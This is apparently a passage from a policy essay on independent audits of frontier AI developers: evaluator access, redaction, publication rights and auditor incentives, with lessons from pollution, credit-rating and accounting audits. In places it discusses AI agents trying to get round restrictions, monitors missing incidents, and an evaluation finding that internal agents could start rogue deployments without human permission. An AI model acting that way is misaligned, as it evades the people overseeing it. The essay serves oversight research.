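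1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The OpenAI pilot uses almost the same claims, and they make it easier to decide what access an evaluator needs. To check the claim about training, an evaluator needs training data and records of what the company rewarded. Checking the claim about tests requires access to the models, checking the one about internal use requires logs, and checking the one about detection requires the raw reasoning and the monitoring systems. A company that refused to show its logs could not say that outsiders had confirmed the claim about internal use.

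The claims still need a standard of proof. No number of clean log entries could prove that a model never attempted subversion, since one more entry could disprove it. The evaluator and the company would have to agree in advance how thorough a search is enough and how often it would catch an attempt. They could estimate the catch rate by planting fake attempts in the logs and counting how many the evaluator found.

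Letting a company choose what evidence auditors see may do more harm than limiting how much they see. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 transcripts of its agents at work, and 500 of them show an agent trying to get round a restriction. An auditor who picks 100 transcripts at random has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 500. If Larkfield chooses the transcripts, it could hand over 9,500 without including any of them, giving the auditor 95 times as much material but no evidence of the problem. This could happen even if Larkfield is honest, since its staff might hand over the files that are best organised.

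Evaluators should therefore be able to choose their own samples and ask for more. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification, as the standards for financial auditors already allow. In the OpenAI pilot, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the initial list, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

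## How can secret material be examined and the findings still be published?

Suppose Larkfield gives an evaluator everything it asks for, and the evaluator learns from the logs that the company's monitors missed a serious incident. The evaluator must then convince people who will never see those logs. Larkfield may have good reasons to keep the logs secret, but it would probably also like to hide the incident, and it would ask for the same redactions for either reason.

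### Four reasons for secrecy

A trade secret is information that would help a competitor. Anthropic gives computing power and training information as examples. An official or an evaluator can read such material without harming Larkfield, as long as it never reaches a rival. The material also loses its value as rivals catch up.

If information that would help an attacker were published, the public would bear most of the harm. If an evaluator finds a wording that gets past Larkfield's weapons filter, other developers should probably be told, since their filters may have the same weakness. Everyone else can be told after Larkfield has fixed the filter. A method for making a virus more dangerous should stay secret much longer, because no software update would make it harmless.

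Customers' conversations contain personal data, and Larkfield can't agree to their release on the customers' behalf. Removing names is often not enough to protect people's identities. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of names, and within days reporters had identified one woman from her searches. An evaluator who wants to know how often customers ask about weapons should get a count instead of the conversations.

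Only a government can decide who may see state secrets, and sometimes the examiner holds those secrets rather than the developer. When the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models in 2024, it had to rely partly on classified information to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and most of Anthropic's staff could not lawfully see that information. Examiners who do this work need security clearance, and they may be unable to tell the developer exactly what its model got right.

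A contract that protects all of this as "confidential information" lets a company cite a strong reason for secrecy when it withholds material for a weak one. Narrower wording only partly solves the problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with the developers' past dealings with evaluators said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

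For example, suppose Larkfield discovers a way to train equally good models with half the computing power. Rivals would pay a lot for the method. An evaluator also needs to know about it, because Larkfield's next model may be much more capable than its safety plan assumes. Publishing the method could speed up every other developer, which might be dangerous. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment. Readers can't tell how much Anthropic was motivated by safety and how much by protecting its lead over competitors.

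### Protecting material during an examination

Evaluators and companies usually start with a confidentiality agreement, which defines the secret material and sets out who may see it, for how long, and the consequences of a breach. The agreement cannot physically prevent a leak, so they also add practical safeguards.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the evaluator sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

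METR checks the backgrounds and references of the people it hires, then trains them with mock questioning. It also warns them about everyday slips, such as putting a sensitive name in a meeting title, which may appear on a screen outside the room. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a certain model could help a listener work out by elimination which models it does have.

When material must not leave the company, an evaluator can examine it in a controlled room. Lawyers in American patent cases often inspect a rival's source code this way. The code sits on a computer without a network connection. The visiting expert can read it, take notes and request printouts of limited portions, but can't copy files. A "data vault" for AI logs could work similarly, with the evaluator's analysis software installed in advance.

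Britain used a more elaborate arrangement for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. From 2010, engineers with British security clearance examined Huawei's code at a centre in Oxfordshire that Huawei owned and paid for. A board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official later began publishing yearly reports on the centre's work. In 2018 and 2019 the board said publicly, without publishing Huawei's code, that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. One problem was that the engineers couldn't confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. An evaluator reading Larkfield's filter code in a locked room would face the same problem.

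An outsider can also run a test without seeing the data at all. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, makes software for this called PySyft. To find out how many of Larkfield's 10,000 agent transcripts show an attempt to get round a restriction, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Larkfield supplies a few invented transcripts in the same format as the real ones.
2. The evaluator writes a program to count the suspicious transcripts, and tries it on the invented ones.
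3. Larkfield checks that the program won't output customers' words or company secrets.
4. Larkfield runs the program on the real transcripts, and the evaluator receives only the count.

The evaluator still needs some assurance that Larkfield ran the right program. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, can produce a signed record of which program ran while hiding the data even from the computer's owner. It can also hide the evaluator's test questions from the developer, which might otherwise train its model on them. OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. The signed record would not show whether Larkfield had left out some transcripts.

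| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Deliberate leaks by people who fear a lawsuit | Little money, but broad wording can also suppress the findings |
| Vetting and training | Hiring careless or compromised staff | Time, and a smaller pool of possible evaluators |
| Codenames and restricted teams | Gossip, and leaks that spread through the organisation | Colleagues can't check one another's work |
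| Controlled room | Copying | Slow work, and the company may see what interests the evaluator |
| Remote testing software | Evaluators seeing raw records | Engineering time; evaluators miss anything the program wasn't written to find |
| Secure enclave | Either side seeing the other's secrets | Special hardware, and people who can check that it works |

These safeguards suit different kinds of secret material. Remote testing works well for personal data, because an evaluator seldom needs to know who a customer was, but it works badly for investigating why the monitors missed an incident. That usually requires someone to read the records and follow up on anything that looks odd.

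### Secrecy rules in three areas of law

Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and any outside experts who help them must protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials are also bound by professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. These rules make it harder for a developer to refuse access by arguing that officials might leak its secrets. They do much less for the public, because they don't require anyone to publish conclusions drawn from the protected information.

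The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets researchers study large platforms' internal data and requires them to publish their results free of charge. Under Article 40, researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the platform. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show how they will protect the data. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to object, and only because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A platform that objects must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

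The platform can therefore argue that its trade secrets need protection, but it does not decide whether they do. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not to AI models as such. Under an equivalent rule for frontier developers, Larkfield would have to persuade an official, not just its own lawyers, that an evaluator should not see a document.

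Weapons inspectors work under even stricter secrecy. Under its standard agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency may have to read especially sensitive design documents on a state's own premises, without taking copies away. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country that faces a surprise "challenge inspection" remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. The country can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular banned chemicals are present. But a country that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have had little testing in practice.

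An AI evaluator could adopt the same principle. If Larkfield refused to reveal how much computing power a training run used, it would have to offer other evidence that the run stayed below an agreed limit. If it offered none, the evaluator would treat the refusal itself as a finding.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February 2026 METR began a trial of many of these ideas with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

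Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish, to give notice rather than to seek approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

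The companies thus controlled which of their secrets METR could publish, but not what it concluded. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval for the report itself. This time it published a conclusion unflattering to the companies, that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust.

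METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This is much more useful than blacked-out text, because the people making the statement have seen what is missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, and METR is open about how it made that judgement. It says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and that it was slow to challenge redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

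The weakest part of the design was that any company could leave the pilot before approving the release of its information, without the public learning that it had taken part. If each company had a 30 per cent chance of an embarrassing result, and half of the companies with such results left, only about 18 per cent of those remaining would have one, so readers would think the industry safer than it is. Readers also couldn't tell whether a fifth company had started and dropped out.

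METR let companies withdraw without public disclosure to get them to join an untried process, and without that option there might have been no report. That reason gets weaker each time the process is repeated. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026, and could make any withdrawal visible by publishing the list of participants before testing starts.

### The dispute over publication rights

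In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators freedom to publish as well as access. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for how such evaluators should report their findings.

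On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

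The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve a new firm's reports until that firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to sign off on entire reports. Its usual practice, it said, is to take out confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

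The fear of leaks is reasonable, because METR has worked inside both companies this year and one careless remark about a training method could help a competitor a great deal. But the proposed remedies have drawbacks. One was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would discourage employees from telling the evaluators anything awkward. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That seems acceptable for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, each company would get a different evaluator, and few people would be able to compare different developers' precautions.

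Evaluators have the opposite fear, that a company will use confidentiality to suppress bad news. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards or legislation, evaluators would be at the companies' mercy. Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's reports gives this view some support, because a new firm has the weakest reputation and the most to lose by complaining. Anthropic could check such reports for errors without having the power to approve them.

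The agreed terms are better for evaluators than the companies' early position. The six METR employees working at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a company veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, and in METR's November reviews this right covered any non-public information. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess, according to terms Mowshowitz quotes.

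| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Withhold any of its own non-public information, or leave silently | METR noted only the redactions it judged highly relevant |
| Anthropic and METR, autumn 2026 | Redact non-public information, but not veto conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
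| Anthropic and new evaluators | Review and sign off reports | Not made public |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but if Apollo asks OpenAI to attest that, for example, a monitor was switched off for two weeks, managers may be able to guess which employee mentioned it. It is safer for Apollo to look for the gap in the monitoring records first, and request an attestation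 only if it can't find it there.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had recent reasons to worry about talking to evaluators. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

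The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), they wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

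OpenAI denied this and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company did not say what they had shared.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute on the published evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and an employee may honestly misjudge what a colleague at METR is allowed to know. But OpenAI hasn't shown publicly that the people it dismissed gave away secrets. Either way, other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of sensitive information, and that at least one of them says it was over his contacts with an evaluator. They don't know what was permitted. The researchers said that the company's communications about the dismissals had weakened its culture of open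 disagreement.

A written rule listing what employees may tell an evaluator without asking a manager would help. The private conversations with staff that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for are of little use if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking. OpenAI could also let a neutral lawyer, bound to secrecy, read its investigation and state publicly whether the evidence supports the charge.

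### Better rules for redaction

Kalkar and colleagues say more research is needed on how to protect proprietary information during evaluations and in reports. Several remedies are already available, but each works for only some kinds of secret.

Under a tiered system, an evaluator writes a full report for people cleared to see the secrets and a shorter one for the public. The Digital Services Act already uses this approach for platforms' yearly audits. A platform may remove confidential passages from the public version but must send regulators the complete report and explain the cuts. Readers of the full version can then check whether the public one is fair. In August, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described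 a higher figure as plausible. METR, which had read the private version, told readers that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Unless the law gives a regulator the full version, tiered disclosure may let a company keep bad news to itself. METR has acknowledged that disclosure duties might also give developers a reason not to look for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying which tests a developer must run, so that skipping them would also be a violation.

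Secrets that lose their value over time can be published after a fixed delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An evaluator could treat a weakness in Larkfield's filter the same way. Trade secrets might need a year, by which time the company would probably have released several newer models. Publishing that late would have little influence on decisions about the original model, but it would let outsiders check whether the evaluator's original summary was honest, which gives the evaluator a reason to be careful from the start. Personal data and instructions for weapons should stay secret indefinitely.

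Evaluators can easily disclose that a company withheld something important, and requiring them to do so changes how readers interpret the rest of the findings. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why. If everyone knows that a seller could prove its product is good, buyers will take silence as a sign that it isn't, so sellers with good products provide the proof. The argument is weaker when a company has an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting trade secrets.

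A notice of redaction is informative only if the permitted grounds for redaction are narrow. Suppose one in five pieces of secret evidence is damaging, and companies redact nine-tenths of the damaging pieces. If narrow rules limit them to redacting a tenth of the harmless pieces, a reader who learns of a redaction should be 69 per cent confident that it hides something damaging. If they redact eight-tenths of the harmless pieces, that figure falls to 22 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent the reader would assume without the notice. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information is too broad for a notice alone to be informative, so METR's additional right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material is very important.

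Someone also has to decide whether a redaction falls within the permitted grounds. In most current agreements, the company makes the final decision, or it is unclear from the terms published so far who does. Binding arbitration would give that decision to a neutral person with permission to read the material. The nearest precedent is an American panel of officials from several agencies that hears appeals against refusals to declassify government documents. Since it began work in 1996, it has released more information from most of the documents it has ruled on. The agencies probably believed their own warnings in at least some of those cases, but people who guard secrets tend to overestimate the harm from releasing them. There is little reason to expect AI companies to be different.

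An arbitrator would need technical knowledge and no ties to a competitor, and few people have both. The arbitrator would also need to work quickly, because a ruling that arrives three months after a model's release is of limited use. If the disputed passage stays secret until the ruling, a company gains by disputing everything, so the agreement could charge the company for objections that fail. Publishing weapons information before the ruling would be worse, because nobody could undo the damage.

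Evaluators also need to be able to report that the evidence they were allowed to use does not settle the question. Financial auditors can issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they can't get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's agreements similarly let its board act when inspectors cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. In 1993, after North Korea refused access to two sites, the board used this power to refer the case to the UN Security Council without proof that any material was missing.

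In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, but did not conclude that the risk was high. If evaluators had to choose between "safe" and "dangerous", they would need evidence of danger to withhold approval, and a company could avoid a bad result by keeping that evidence secret.

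Evaluators may use a finding of "insufficient evidence" to avoid offending anyone. They should have to name the missing evidence, say who withheld it, and explain what would change their minds. Laws that require audits should specify that such a finding does not count as a pass. Otherwise Larkfield could satisfy the law by hiring a competent auditor and showing it almost nothing.

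## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and does it change the findings?

An auditor with full access and a right to publish may still have a reason to find nothing wrong. If Larkfield chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor that honestly reports a serious fault may lose next year's contract, and other developers may notice and hire a more lenient one. This conflict of interest will soon matter in practice, because the White House accord leaves each of its six signatories to hire its own auditor.

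### A simple model of the auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault in Larkfield's weapons filter. It can report the fault and risk losing the client, or issue a clean report and risk discovery. If it cares only about money, honesty pays when

d × P > q × V

Here d is the chance that someone catches a false clean report, and P is the penalty, which is everything the auditor would then lose. q is the chance that the auditor loses the client by honestly reporting bad findings, and V is the value of that client's future business.

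Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield's future business is worth $3 million to the auditor and an unfavourable report has a 50 per cent chance of losing it. Reporting the fault then has an expected cost of $1.5 million. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a 5 per cent chance of discovery, which would cost it $10 million in fines and lost clients. The expected cost of hiding the fault is therefore $500,000, which is $1 million less than the expected cost of reporting it.

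Two reforms change this calculation. Under random assignment, an outside authority picks the auditor by lot and Larkfield can't dismiss the auditor, which might lower q to 10 per cent. Under re-inspection, a second team repeats some of the auditor's tests without warning, which might raise d to 20 per cent. The table shows how each reform affects a large firm that would lose $10 million if caught and a small one that has only $2 million to lose.

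| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of lying, large firm | Expected cost of lying, small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield chooses; little checking | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Random assignment only | $300,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Re-inspection only | $1.5 million | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $2 million | $400,000 |

Either reform is enough to make honesty pay for the large firm, but the small firm needs both.

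The model leaves out several things. Proper testing costs money, so an auditor that writes a clean report without doing the work saves that money and keeps the client. Companies that can choose their auditor will also tend to hire firms that were lenient from the start, so reports can become too favourable without any auditor deciding to lie. V can also be much larger than the audit fee. For example, Accenture, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also has a commercial partnership with the company to bring its AI models to businesses.

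### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these reforms comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and sent a report to the regulator. The safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples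 properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
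2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

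The researchers also sent the engineers to some plants in the old system to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as above the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying.

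The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the trial. This also gives some reason to think that auditors can be impartial about the companies they work with if they have the right incentives.

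About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the new system. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on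 them.

Because chance decided which plants entered the new system, the trial shows that the package caused the improvement, but not how much each of the four changes contributed. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give clear answers. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee without doing more work. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

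The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, the pollution auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, interrupting a decline. But the bonus started for all these plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though the second figure depends on strong assumptions. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as re-inspectors colluding with auditors. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

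### Audits of clothing and toy factories

Western brands pay private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, but these checks can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audits recorded 8 per cent fewer violations (about 0.6) when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before. A returning auditor might be friendlier with the managers, or might look for the same problems again.

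By contrast, each additional course taken by a team's most highly trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations, so four or five extra courses were associated with as large a difference as who paid for the audit.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which rules out explanations based on its lasting characteristics, such as its industry. They also accounted for how many audits the factory had already had. But the findings are still correlations, because nobody randomly assigned who would pay. Nor did engineers return to count the actual violations. If brands tended to make factories pay when conditions were better, auditors may have reported fewer violations partly because there were fewer. Interviews with people at the auditing company suggested that brands did not decide this way, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule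 it out.

The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that disliked a report had less power to punish the auditor. The data also come from a single auditing company, so they can't show what happens when a factory looks for a more lenient one. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that who can dismiss the auditor matters more than who pays.

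### Credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

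When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average increase was equivalent to moving about one bond in five up a category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

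This is fairly good evidence that charging issuers caused S&P's ratings to rise, because a general improvement in the bond market should have affected Moody's ratings too. It is weaker evidence that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than those paid by investors, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. This may be because companies tell more to an agency they have hired. Both accounts could be partly right, since ratings may have become more informative in general while remaining too generous to the best customers.

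Later evidence is less favorable to the issuer-pays model. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could try another. John Griffin and Dragon Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these packages more accurately than the team that dealt with the business.

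Making investors pay doesn't remove the problem, because investors have preferences too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that these preferences can bias ratings, although scrutiny from the company's own investors can counteract the bias. Similarly, a fund that paid for Larkfield's audit might hope for a bad report if it had bet against Larkfield's shares.

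An AI developer could argue that, like a bond issuer, it will be more open with an auditor it has chosen, and that may be true of voluntary audits. A legal right of access would give auditors much of the same information without giving the developer the power to dismiss them.

### The American accounting board

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Until then, American accountants had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. The board is a nonprofit corporation that inspects the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards and can fine or ban auditors.

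Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although the law now gives the choice to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. The law also bars auditors from selling some other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. In the model, inspections raise d, fines and bans raise P, and the ban on other services lowers V. But a company can still replace an auditor it finds too strict, so q falls much less than under random assignment.

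Public companies and broker-dealers must pay an annual fee to support the PCAOB. For 2026 these fees total $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The fee funds the board's oversight rather than the audits themselves, and a company can't withhold it because inspectors criticised its auditor.

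The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and firms with fewer at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, review the working papers and publish a report on the failures they find. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Inspections depend on firms not knowing in advance which audits inspectors will examine. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of those audits.

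There is reasonable evidence that inspections have improved audits. Inspections reached different companies' auditors at different times, so Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared changes among companies that the new system had reached with changes among those it had not, as Chicago Booth's *2015-16 IGM Year in Review* describes. After inspections began, share prices responded more strongly to surprising earnings announcements, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Inspections probably caused this change, but it measures investors' beliefs rather than the quality of the audits. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux studied the audits themselves, comparing auditors the board could inspect with those it could not because foreign governments refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors within the inspectors' reach were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to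 report weaknesses in its controls. This comparison is less secure because governments didn't decide at random whether to admit inspectors, but it measures something closer to auditors' honesty.

The board's fee does not protect it from politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In January 2026 the SEC cut the budget by 9.4 per cent and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, as CFO Dive reported. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Automatic federal spending cuts also apply to the board, even though taxpayers don't fund it.

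The SEC also replaced most of the board's members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that he is a retired auditor from EY, one of the firms the board inspects, and that new administrations often replace the board's members. In September, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asked whether the SEC or the new board might be diluting the findings about the largest firms. The question is not evidence that they are, but if inspectors report fewer failures, outsiders need another way to tell whether audits have improved or inspectors have become lenient.

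### Ways to pay for AI audits

Proposals for AI audits try in different ways to keep the auditor's income from depending on whether the developer likes the report, but each still leaves the auditor dependent on someone.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | What an auditor could still lose by being honest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an auditor | Developer | The contract, and work from other developers |
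| Pooled mandatory fees | Fund administrator | Future assignments, if the administrator favours the industry |
| Opt-in clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Future assignments, if the developer leaves |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund; developers usually choose whom to admit | The next grant, or access to the developer |
| Government contract | Government agency | The next contract, if the result embarrasses a minister |
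| Company-funded trust | Trustees | Little, until the trust needs more money |

Kalkar and colleagues have worked out the first alternative in the most detail. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. A fund administrator would assign and pay the auditors, and neither developers nor auditors would help govern the fund. Auditors would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. Larkfield could object to an auditor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't propose one it preferred.

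Auditors would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, so it would have less chance to reward convenient ones. Part of the fund would form a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto its use.

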